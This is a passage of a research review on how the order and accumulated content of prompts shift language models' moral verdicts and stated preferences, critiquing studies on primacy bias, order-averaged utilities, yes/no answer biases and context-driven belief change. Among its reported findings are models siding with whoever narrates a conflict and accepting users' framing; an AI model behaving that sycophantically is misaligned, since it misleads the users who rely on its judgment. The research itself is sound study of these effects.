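Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make the boldest claim for the architectural view in *Bias by Necessity*, which presents three theorems about any model that uses causal masking. The first is that primacy bias is unavoidable. The second is that an irrelevant number placed before a question must influence the answer, an effect known as anchoring. The third concerns the number of runs needed to remove order effects by averaging over every possible order, which is 3,628,800 for ten items.

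The first theorem proves less than its name suggests. Wu, Guo and Yiu define primacy bias as any change in the output when the input is reversed, so a model that always favoured the last argument would qualify. They also assume that the output depends on position, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A supporting lemma states that earlier positions always receive more total attention than later ones. Its proof cancels the attention that two positions receive from later tokens, which is valid only if both receive the same amount. This is a useful simplification in a four-token example, but the lemma fails for a model that attends much more to recent tokens.

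The theorem about how much computation full counterbalancing needs is sound, but it matters little for a choice between two options, which can be presented in only two orders. Even for long lists, an approximate answer is practical. By the paper's bound, averaging over 100 random orders leaves an expected error of at most five percentage points in the probability of an answer.

The paper's experiments used 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, all several generations old. Each model estimated quantities such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica after reading an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences. Anchoring rates ranged from 38% to 51% among the models with published results. These results confirm that position can affect a numerical estimate in older models, but they do not show how large the effect is in current models or whether it extends to moral questions.

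### Patterns that change with length, model and layout

The bias changes as the context window fills up, whereas it should be fairly stable if architecture fixed it. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. The U-shape was strongest when the input filled no more than half of the window. In longer inputs, the advantage of the beginning faded but the advantage of the end remained. When the input filled the whole window, accuracy tended to rise the closer the passage was to the end.

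Distance decay could explain part of this change, because the beginning gets farther from the question as the input grows. But the change came when the input filled about half of the context window, even though window sizes differed greatly between models. A fixed penalty per token would not predict this. Veseli and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, that the models may have trained mostly on shorter texts. Whatever the cause, a principle stated at the start of an agent's session could move from a favored position to the worst one as the window fills.

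The direction of the bias also differs between models that all use causal masking. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) used random tokens to remove meaning from the test. One token appeared several times, each time followed by a different token, and they measured which of those following tokens the model predicted when the repeated token came up again. On average over 5,000 prompts, Mistral favoured the tokens that had followed the latest occurrences. Gemma 2 favoured those from the middle when there were few repetitions and later ones when there were many.

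Falcon-Mamba, which favored the earliest occurrences, is a state-space model, not a transformer. It compresses what it has read into a running summary of fixed size, much as the belief-adjustment model compresses earlier items into a single belief. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) found the opposite for other state-space models. It compared a transformer with two state-space models of similar size and training data, moving one useful document through ten positions in 800 questions. The transformer was 5.2 points more accurate when the document came first than when it was in the middle. The state-space models had no such advantage, but all three models were 7.5 to 10.5 points more accurate when the document came last.

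This comparison supports the idea that attention causes primacy, but the layout of the prompt mattered just as much. On a set of 200 questions, a state-space model that had shown no primacy effect showed one of 10.3 points when the question was stated both before and after the documents. A different template cut the transformer's primacy effect from 7.0 points to 0.5.

Reasoning before answering also flattens the curve. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was much less sensitive to position with its thinking mode on. Among 65 questions on which thinking helped, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% and had not picked out the most relevant document in 28%. The bias is more a tendency of quick answers than a fixed limit of the architecture, since extra reasoning can largely remove it.

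### Finding an argument and weighing it

Most of this evidence concerns retrieval, where the model has to find the one passage that contains the answer. A value judgment usually involves several considerations that are all easy to find. Grok 4.1 Fast was comparing two short situations and is very unlikely to have missed the squirrel, yet its verdict depended on which situation came first.

Veseli and colleagues found some evidence that position matters less once a model has found what it needs. They paired each question that required reasoning with a simpler one about a fact needed to answer it. When a model answered the simpler question correctly, its accuracy on the reasoning question varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all. If moral reasoning works the same way, the U-shape would matter mainly in long contexts, where an agent might overlook a consideration.

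But these reasoning questions had correct answers, so they did not test how a model weighs competing arguments. *Tampered ML* (2026) comes closer to testing judgment by asking models to compare an original machine-learning experiment with a version containing a planted flaw. Models often chose the original in only one of the two orders, usually when it came first. In the order where they succeeded, the more capable models had identified the planted flaw in over 86% of the cases examined, so most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses. The check did not cover the order in which they failed, where they may have missed the flaw or noticed it and given it too little weight.

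The theories of influence do not settle this either, because they estimate how much the output depends on a token but not in which direction. An early argument could have a large influence by persuading the model, by changing how it interprets the next argument, or by making the next one look stronger in contrast. The contrast would appear as a recency effect in the verdict, even though the early argument caused it. The view is also hard to reconcile with the finding that biased turns in a conversation have similar effects wherever they occur.

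### Testing the view on moral verdicts

A direct test would change how a model handles position and check whether its moral verdicts change too. Behera and colleagues recommend training transformers, state-space models and hybrids on the same data with the same positional setup, so that only the architecture differs. Researchers could add versions with weaker and stronger distance penalties, then give every model the same dilemmas with the considerations in both orders. They would also ask each model to list the considerations, to separate retrieval failures from differences in weighting. If a stronger penalty moved verdicts toward the last argument while the lists stayed complete, that would supply the missing evidence linking architecture to value judgments. If only retrieval changed, the architectural view would explain little about those judgments.

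Comparing released models cannot replace this test. Kimi K3, for example, has a one-million-token context window and no positional encoding, but it also differs from competing models in size, training data and most of its layers.

A cheaper experiment would use an existing open model and two arguments of equal length. Researchers could give both arguments the same position numbers and block attention between them, so that their order could not affect the verdict. They could then restore the different position numbers and the attention between arguments one at a time. If the order effect returned with the position numbers, distance would be responsible. If it returned only when the second argument could attend to the first, the model would be interpreting the later argument in light of the earlier one, as Asch believed people do.

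## The view that balanced questioning reveals a stable judgment

Asch's explanation and the architectural one both treat an order effect as a change in how a judge weighs the content. Order might instead change a model's answer without changing its preference. To report a preference, a model has to pick a letter, number or word from the prompt, and that choice may have its own bias. Order effects would then be noise from the answer format, and balanced questioning could remove them.

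Suppose a model would save a child rather than a painting 80% of the time if position had no influence, and being listed first raises an option's chances by 15 percentage points. The model then chooses the child 95% of the time when the child is listed first and 65% when the child is listed second. The bias favors each option in one of the two orders, so averaging the results gives the original 80%.

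The main argument for this view is that averaging the answers across orders produces fairly coherent rankings of hundreds of outcomes, and stances that stay largely the same when the questions are asked in other ways. If the answers reflected only presentation order, averaging would produce only ties.

### Rankings from averaged choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing each pair from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%. They asked about each pair in both orders, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and pooled the answers.

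They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², because preferences can waver. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a utility of 1, y has a utility of 0 and both variances are 1, x should win 76% of the time. A good fit means that a single scale of utilities can reproduce a model's choices across many pairs.

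The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes had a less than 1% probability of forming a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would make that probability 25%. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed similar when the researchers changed the option labels, reworded or translated the question, or placed it after long passages about software. In larger models, the researchers could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the rankings are not just a product of the fitting method.

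These averaged choices clearly have structure, but averaging hides how much order affected each one. Wasson and colleagues kept the two orders separate, which gave them 60 sets of choices between pairs of wrongs, 12 for each model. In 36 of the 60, the choices fitted a ranking, meaning that in every pair the model gave the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least one half. A random set would do this only about once in 400 tries, because there are about 2.1 million ways to settle the 21 pairs in a set and only 5,040 of them form a ranking of seven items.

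Most of these rankings were weak. Only eight of the 60 sets passed when the required probability was 90% instead of 50%, and six of those eight came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets met a looser definition of coherence, in which a model draws each choice from a mixture of several rankings.

A coherent ranking in one order is weak evidence of a value, because position bias alone can also produce one. If a tester lists the wrongs in a fixed sequence and shows the earlier one first in every pair, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce that sequence exactly, and reversing every pair will reverse the ranking. Something close to this happened in one of Grok's sets, where physical harm fell from the worst of seven wrongs to the second least bad when the order changed.

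When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models fitted a single ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 rankings or failed rankings that went into it. Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created the apparent hierarchy.

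This is a serious problem for using a pooled ranking to predict a model's choice in a particular case. It is a weaker objection to averaging the two orders of a single pair, because the pooled figures combined six groups of situations, and a model could reasonably find disloyalty worse in one story than in another.

### What a yes-or-no answer combines

Swapping the order of two options balances their positions, but a yes-or-no question has other sources of bias. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The model may object to the act, but it may also lean toward the word "no", toward whichever word comes second, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes.

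Huang designed tests to separate these influences and ran them 1.35 million times, on 20 moral dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations. The basic tool is a pair of questions about the same decision, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Someone who favors diverting the trolley should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses diverting the trolley when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Huang calculates two quantities from them:

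z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first, z, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favor). The second, b, measures the bias toward "yes", and is negative when the bias is toward "no". A model that answers "no" to both questions has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so it shows no stance (z = 0) and a complete bias toward "no" (b = −1).

If "yes" always comes first in the prompt, b still mixes the word with its position. Huang therefore repeats both questions with "no" first. Writing b₁ for the bias when "yes" comes first and b₂ for the bias when "no" does, the two parts are

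position = ½(b₁ − b₂)

word = ½(b₁ + b₂).

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b₁ was −0.91, the largest in the study. It splits into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for position, which implies that b₂ was −0.49. The model was biased toward "no" and toward the second option, so the two biases added together when "no" came second and partly cancelled when it came first.

Because "yes" always affirms what the question proposes, a model that favors "yes" could still be favoring either the word or the act of affirming. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, A and B, and independently varied the question, the meaning of each label and the printed order, which gives eight combinations. Huang calls any remaining preference for the affirmative answer "verdict attachment". The table shows three models with reasoning off.

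| | Bias with "yes" first (b₁) | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Luna would look nearly unbiased in an ordinary test with reversed questions, yet it had the largest verdict attachment. Its word score covers both the word "yes" and the act of affirming, so a bias toward affirming and a bias against the word could have cancelled each other out. The attachment appeared with every set of labels Huang tried. The attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as Luna reasoned more, while b₁ hardly changed, so the ordinary test would not have shown this improvement either.

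The averaging view therefore requires a tester to balance more than printed order. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" leaves the word bias and the verdict attachment in place. Asking the opposite question as well removes both from z, provided they are equally strong in the two questions.

Huang also checked z against two methods that avoid yes-or-no answers. In one, models used several numerical scales to rate how acceptable each course of action was. In the other, they stated a decision in their own words, and a separate model classified it. About 97.5% of the 23,035 free-text answers committed to one course. The stances in these answers had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and z.

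This agreement is the best evidence for a stable judgment, because a bias toward "no" cannot influence an answer given without options. However, the main comparisons used 18 well-known dilemmas, which the models may have seen in training. A model that remembers a verdict on the trolley problem could repeat it in every format, and that would not show how it handles an unfamiliar conflict.

### Robust models and merely decided ones

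A model can also pass a test of order because its mind is already made up on the questions asked. Huang describes this with the equation

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's stance is θ, the bias shifts it by m, and s sets how gradually the answer changes from one option to the other. The table uses an invented model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1.

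| Stance (θ) | p₊ | p₋ | Measured bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The model is equally susceptible in every row, but the full bias appears only when the model has no preference. When it has a strong stance, both probabilities are already close to one, which Huang calls saturation. A tester who used only easy dilemmas would wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

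Three configurations had small measured biases, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little bias, so it was probably robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fitted equation suggests that large biases toward "no" and toward the first option offset each other. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data could not show whether it was susceptible.

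The same equation explains why averaging can work even when the bias is large. Because m is equally strong in both directions, z always has the same sign as θ. Averaging can therefore understate how strongly a model prefers an option, but it still identifies the preferred option. If the bias is stronger in one order than in the other, averaging can identify the wrong one. Asch's explanation implies such an imbalance, since the first argument might change the meaning of the second more in one order than in the other.

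### Breaking a tie or overriding a preference

An order effect does little harm when a model has no preference and simply takes the first option, but it does more harm when it makes the model choose an option it likes less. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) separated these cases by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model almost always gives its most likely answer at a temperature of 0 and gives less likely answers more often at 1.

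They call a preference robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and still favors it at temperature 1. They call it fragile if the model's choice follows position at temperature 0, but the model picks one option significantly more often at temperature 1 when both orders are pooled. If it picks neither option significantly more often, they call the model indifferent.

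In their illustration, option A is worth 5, option B is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, the first option always wins, so when the order is balanced, each option gets half the choices and the preference for B doesn't show. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Overall, B wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

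Yin and colleagues tested three small models from 2024 on résumés and on wall colors for a child's room. In all 12 combinations of model and color quality, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a significant preference for one color. In one résumé comparison, one candidate was 1.5 times as likely to win as the other. Order had therefore overridden real preferences, if a consistent majority counts as a preference. However, the researchers deliberately picked closely matched options, so the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary choices.

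The direction of the bias depended on the quality of the options. All three models favored the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, although they switched at different quality levels. GPT-4o-mini switched between the second and third of four quality levels for colors, but between the first and second for résumés. Yin and colleagues suggest that the models may compare each option with an implicit standard, which exaggerates the appeal of a good first option and the faults of a bad one.

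If moral choices work the same way, a model might favor the first of two benefits and the second of two harms. The findings on résumés and paint are not enough to assume this, but the possibility is a reason to test both kinds of choice. Averaging over both orders can still work when the bias changes with quality, because the bias can cancel within each pair. A greater problem is that asking only once in each order at temperature 0 can make a weak preference look like indifference. Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature or reading the output probabilities directly avoids this.

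### The case against an underlying value

Averaging a model's answers always produces a number, whether or not the model has an opinion. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, had versions of Phi-3-mini answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political attitudes. Reversing the order of the answer options shifted the average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, toward the options that came later. When the model answered as an American, its average was 0.47 with the original order and 0.26 with the reversed one.

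The midpoint is about 0.37. On the averaging view, this is the model's opinion with the bias removed, but a model with no opinion and a strong tendency to choose later options would also produce a midpoint, and we can't tell these cases apart from the two averages alone. Phi-3-mini is very small, so the size of the shift may not carry over to current models, but the same problem of interpretation applies to them.

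Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found large shifts in bigger models too. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions and varied either the direction of the answer scale or the form of the reply (a number or words). These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a similar scale, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries. The effect of a cosmetic change could therefore be larger than the difference between two countries' answers.

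Khan and colleagues' second experiment challenges *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in both orders, using a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and also found unequal values. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

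Order cannot explain this difference, because Khan and colleagues balanced it in both versions. The unequal values remained when they reversed the order but disappeared once GPT-4o could decline to choose. Someone who thinks the model has an underlying preference might reply that the neutral option masked a weak one, or that GPT-4o had been trained to give diplomatic answers. Even so, the averaged ranking would describe only what GPT-4o does when it has to choose, and an agent can often do something else, such as ask the user.

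The order of a model's own output also matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested models on personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither. They gave their verdict before the explanation in one condition and after it in another. The table compares the resulting changes in verdict with how often a model's verdict varied over three identical runs.

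| | Disagreement over identical runs | Verdict changed when the explanation came first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% |

The gap probably overstates the effect. The first column covers nearly 3,000 posts, and for most of them the verdict was that the other party was to blame, which is the most stable verdict. The second covers 100 posts that the researchers drew evenly from the four kinds of verdict, so it contains a larger share of difficult cases. Still, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict more than five times as often as it disagreed with itself, and that difference is hard to attribute to the choice of posts alone.

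Writing an explanation first also gives the model more text to read before it decides. The change may therefore reflect further deliberation more than formatting noise. If so, an average over the two conditions would mix a quick verdict with a considered one, and it is unclear why that mix should count as the model's real judgment. In the wider set of tests, 19.4% of verdicts still changed across four models built to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude.

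One pattern in the same study favors the averaging view. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered the wording of the posts, a model was more likely to change its verdict on posts where its answers had already varied between identical runs. Verdicts of "no one at fault" changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts against the other party. Huang's equation predicts this, because the format determines the verdict only when a case is close.

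Reversing the options can also change whether a model answers at all. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked four OpenAI models about the footbridge dilemma, in which someone could save five people by pushing one to their death. When the options changed from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", o3, a 2025 reasoning model, refused 28% of the time instead of 55% and answered "no" 66% of the time instead of 40%. A tester who discarded refusals and averaged the remaining answers across both orders would miss most of this change.

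Other changes in wording mattered far more than order. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in the trolley problem 14% of the time, whether "yes" or "no" came first, but 100% of the time when Himmelreich described the situation instead of only naming it. Most of its answers to the version that only named it were refusals or evasions, so a safety filter may have been hiding a stable view. Himmelreich also considers whether models construct each answer from the prompt, with no lasting disposition behind it, and concludes that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

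### Order consistency without better judgment

If consistent answers showed that a model had a settled moral view, making the model more consistent should improve its judgment in other ways. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* with a small version of Google's Gemma 4. The model wrote competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, then compared them in both orders to pick the better ones. Training rewarded the winning arguments and treated a comparison as a tie if its result changed with the order.

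| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed with option order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Cases in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables matched to the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training more than halved the order effect, but the model remained about as sycophantic as before. The second row of the table covers cases in which the model was given the same conflict from each side and agreed with both. This is also a kind of inconsistency, because the verdict depended on who described the conflict. Low sensitivity to order therefore does not show that a judgment is stable in other respects.

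Order consistency was also easy to produce without training. Adding four randomly chosen examples to the prompt cut the flip rate to 4.3%, but the model sided with the narrator 48.8% of the time. These results come from one small model and a single run of each training method, but all three methods De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried reduced order effects without reducing sycophancy.

None of this rules out a stable preference, since a model could have a lasting tendency to please whoever is speaking. A better test is whether order-averaged choices predict what a model does when nobody asks for its preferences. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who asked open questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. Without a list of options, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This is good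 evidence for the averaging view, although naming a painting is still a statement rather than an action.

A stronger experiment would first measure an agent's order-averaged preference between, for example, protecting a stranger's privacy and finishing a task quickly. The agent would then do realistic work in which the two conflict, with the relevant facts appearing in different orders in its files and messages. If the averaged preference is real, it should predict the agent's actions in either order, and most wrong predictions should occur where the preference was weak. If the actions follow the order even where the preference was strong, or if the preference disappears once the agent can ask the user, the averages reflect the questionnaire more than a stable judgment by the agent.

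## The view that accumulated content matters more than its position

Averaging over orders can recover a stable judgment only if the judgment stays the same while the agent works. According to a fourth view, it often does not. On this view, an agent's accumulated context, meaning everything it has read or written in the session before the question, can change its values, and the position of each item matters much less. For example, an agent that has read a long defense of tradition would lean toward tradition whether it read the text at the start of the session or just before the question.

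Accumulated content could plausibly matter more than its position because of how language models predict text. To predict the next words well, a model has to infer from the context what kind of document it is continuing and what kind of person is writing it. Evidence about this can come from anywhere in a session, and a long session contains a lot of it. Position may decide between two evenly matched options, but content can give the agent new reasons, or a different outlook that it applies to every later question.

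### Beliefs before and after a task

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three stages. A model answered a question, worked on a task that filled its context window, and then answered the same question again. Some questions asked it to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. Others required an action, and a second model classified the position that action reflected. In one of these, an agent at a border checkpoint had to approve or deny entry to an applicant with no documents.

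The task in the middle took four forms. In debates, two models that disagreed about a moral dilemma or a risky user request argued for ten rounds. In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as citing facts or encouraging empathy. In reading, a model summarized one of 14 political works, cut off at 80,000 words, then answered questions on 51 policy issues. In research, it searched the web for material about the same works. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's position changed, first for stated beliefs and then for actions.

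| | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |
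| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |

Geng and colleagues chose dilemmas and requests on which models from different companies already disagreed, so many of them were probably close calls. The debate figures therefore do not mean that GPT-5 would abandon half of its moral views after an argument. Some of GPT-5's changes may also have been toward caution. Claude often refused the risky requests, which made it more likely to persuade its partner that they were harmful.

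Some of the changes may also be due to chance. The design has no condition in which a model answers twice with nothing in between, and the statistical tests compare the changes after reading with zero, as if a model that had read nothing would always repeat its answer. This is a minor problem for stated beliefs, at least for GPT-5, which changed only 1.7% of its answers after research. The action figures are harder to interpret. Grok 4 changed 23.3% of its actions after reading a long text and 24.7% after research, even though research typically left only short excerpts and summaries in its context. Since the rate hardly depended on how much the model had read, it could largely reflect variation between runs.

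The direction of the changes is better evidence that content caused them, because stated beliefs tended to move toward the politics of the text. Grok 4 changed an average of 34% of its choices after the seven conservative works and 20% after the seven progressive ones. Geng and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to the models' progressive starting positions, which left more room to move to the right. On a 0–100 scale, Grok 4 moved an average of 54.7 points away from its initial positions after Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. It moved about one point or less on average after each progressive work, so many of the choices that changed after those works may have been close calls or chance.

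The amount of reading also mattered, though not in every case. Geng and colleagues gave four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works, chosen because they produced visible changes. Longer reading of the conservative works generally changed more beliefs, while the progressive works changed beliefs early or not at all. In the persuasion experiments, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation continued.

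Another experiment suggests why position might matter little in a long text. For each of ten policy questions, Geng and colleagues found the sentences closest to the topic and either masked them or showed the model only those sentences. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases both when the 200 closest sentences were masked and when it read only those 200, so either part of the text was enough. If many passages push in the same direction, moving any one of them should make little difference.

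### Separating exposure from recency

Geng and colleagues gave the model one work per reading run and asked the questions right after it, so they did not vary the order of the texts. Each work was both new to the model and the most recent thing in its context. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot show whether the new content or its recency changed the model's answers.

A moved-block test can separate the effect of content from the effect of its position. The tester moves the block of interest within the history and changes nothing else. Suppose an agent supports strict immigration controls in 20% of runs after a session of routine filler, and in 50% of runs when it reads a conservative book just before the question. The table shows what two extreme explanations predict.

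| What the agent reads | If only exposure matters | If only recency matters |
|---|---|---|
| Filler alone | 20% | 20% |
| Filler, then the book | 50% | 50% |
| The book, then filler | 50% | 20% |

A before-and-after design gives only the first two rows, where the explanations predict the same result, so the third row is needed to distinguish them. The first row is still necessary because without it the tester cannot tell whether the book had any effect.

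### Judging many items in one conversation

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, included a moved-block test in a larger study of whether a model judges an item fairly after making many similar judgments. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The study repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls.

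Temkit interprets its average shift of about five percentage points as a move toward "no", but the paper's formula implies a move toward "yes". The bias score is the change in the share of "no" answers after mostly-"no" and balanced histories, but the change in the share of "yes" answers after mostly-"yes" histories. The table converts all three scores to the same direction.

| Earlier answers | Reported score | Change in "yes" answers |
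|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Every kind of history made the models say "yes" more often, by about nine points on average, and a string of "no" answers had a larger effect than a string of "yes" answers. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five example comments in all ten runs without a history and approved it in all ten after a mostly-"no" history. The probability it assigned to "Yes" as its first word also rose after both kinds of one-sided history.

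The history changed the judgments, but the models were not simply repeating their earlier answers. They were more lenient after many rejections, which looks more like the contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model, where an item seems better after bad ones. However, a balanced history had nearly the same effect as a mostly-"no" one, so the contrast is small. Most of the change seems to come from having made earlier judgments at all.

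The kind of content still mattered. Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgments with 50 factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and tested two small models on code review. The shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. The number of turns was the same, so the length of the conversation cannot explain the difference.

The effect was also larger on uncertain items. The average score was −0.135 where a model's answers had varied most without a history, compared with −0.041 where the model had always given the same answer. This matches Huang's finding that a bias shows most clearly when a model has no strong stance. Five turns had almost the same effect on the overall score as fifty. In a separate test of output probabilities, however, Llama 3.2 3B showed a larger shift after fifty turns than after five.

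In the moved-block test, Temkit placed five "no"-leaning turns at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout, and balanced the other 45 turns. The same two small models then reviewed code. The average scores were −0.36 with the five turns at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread throughout, and the differences were well within what chance would produce. Temkit concludes that position does not matter.

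The similar scores are much weaker evidence against the architectural view than they first appear, because the five-turn block itself may have had no effect. Fully balanced histories of 50 turns had shifted the same models on the same items by −0.30 and −0.45, an average of about −0.38. Adding the block therefore made no visible difference, so moving it could not show whether position matters. The manipulation was also weak, since adding five "no" answers to 45 balanced ones raises the share of "no" only from 50% to about 55%.

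The study also provides only indirect evidence about moral verdicts. Deciding whether a comment is appropriate is close to a value judgment, but the moved-block test covered only code review. The healthcare chats described earlier also showed that accumulated judgments do not always have a large effect.

### An actor's past conduct

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) told a model to act as a person such as Alex, gave it a record of one thing Alex had done the previous week, and then asked it to make an unrelated moral choice. In one case, a utility company had credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and the model chose whether to return all of it, half or none. The recorded act was good, neutral or bad, while the decision stayed the same. La Cava and Tagarelli rotated the answer labels and read the model's probability for each option directly.

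The study covered eight open models with one to nine billion parameters. In five of them, a good record made the most moral choice significantly more likely than a bad record did. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B, at 15.4 percentage points, and close to zero in OLMo 2 1B. Most of the difference came from the good records, since the effect of bad records rarely differed clearly from that of neutral ones. When the prompt contained three records, the effect generally grew with the number of good ones, as the accumulated-content view predicts.

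Two controls make the interpretation less certain. In the first, someone else did the good deed. This reduced the effect in four models, but the deed still changed the choice in three. The second replaced the good deed with a pleasant event that had no moral content. The good deed had a clearly larger effect than the pleasant event in only two of the eight models, so in the other six the tests could not distinguish a response to moral conduct from a response to good news.

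A model acting as Alex might also treat the record as evidence of what Alex would do, since someone who helped a neighbor last week may well be more likely to return the money. If the model is predicting Alex's behavior, a different choice does not show that the model's own values have changed.

La Cava and Tagarelli also identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separated good records from neutral ones. Adding this direction to a prompt with a neutral record made the moral choice up to 17.1 points more likely, and subtracting it made the choice up to 16.4 points less likely. In six of the eight models, the direction they selected came from the last token of the prompt, after the description of the decision. The model's activity therefore still reflected the record when it made the choice, as it would have to for old content to keep its influence. But only a short description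 and the options came between the record and the answer, and they did not move the record further back. Their experiment shows that the content matters, but not how long the effect would last in an agent's session.

### Older rounds in repeated games

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that older content keeps its influence. In its experiments, copies of the same model played up to 500 rounds of games in which each player could cooperate for the common good or defect for private gain. The players could see between 0 and 80 of the latest rounds. If only the most recent events mattered, showing a player 80 rounds instead of two would make little difference, because the latest two are visible either way.

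The length of the history often made a large difference to cooperation. Across seven open models and four games, cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. But this comparison does not hold the recent rounds constant, because players with longer memories defect more, so their latest two rounds also contain more defections.

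A game that mixes players with short and long histories largely avoids this problem. In a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund, Liu and colleagues gave one copy of GPT-OSS-20B the latest two rounds and the other two copies the latest 80. The copy with two rounds cooperated 33 percentage points more often. Since all three had the same latest two rounds, the older rounds must have affected the other two copies.

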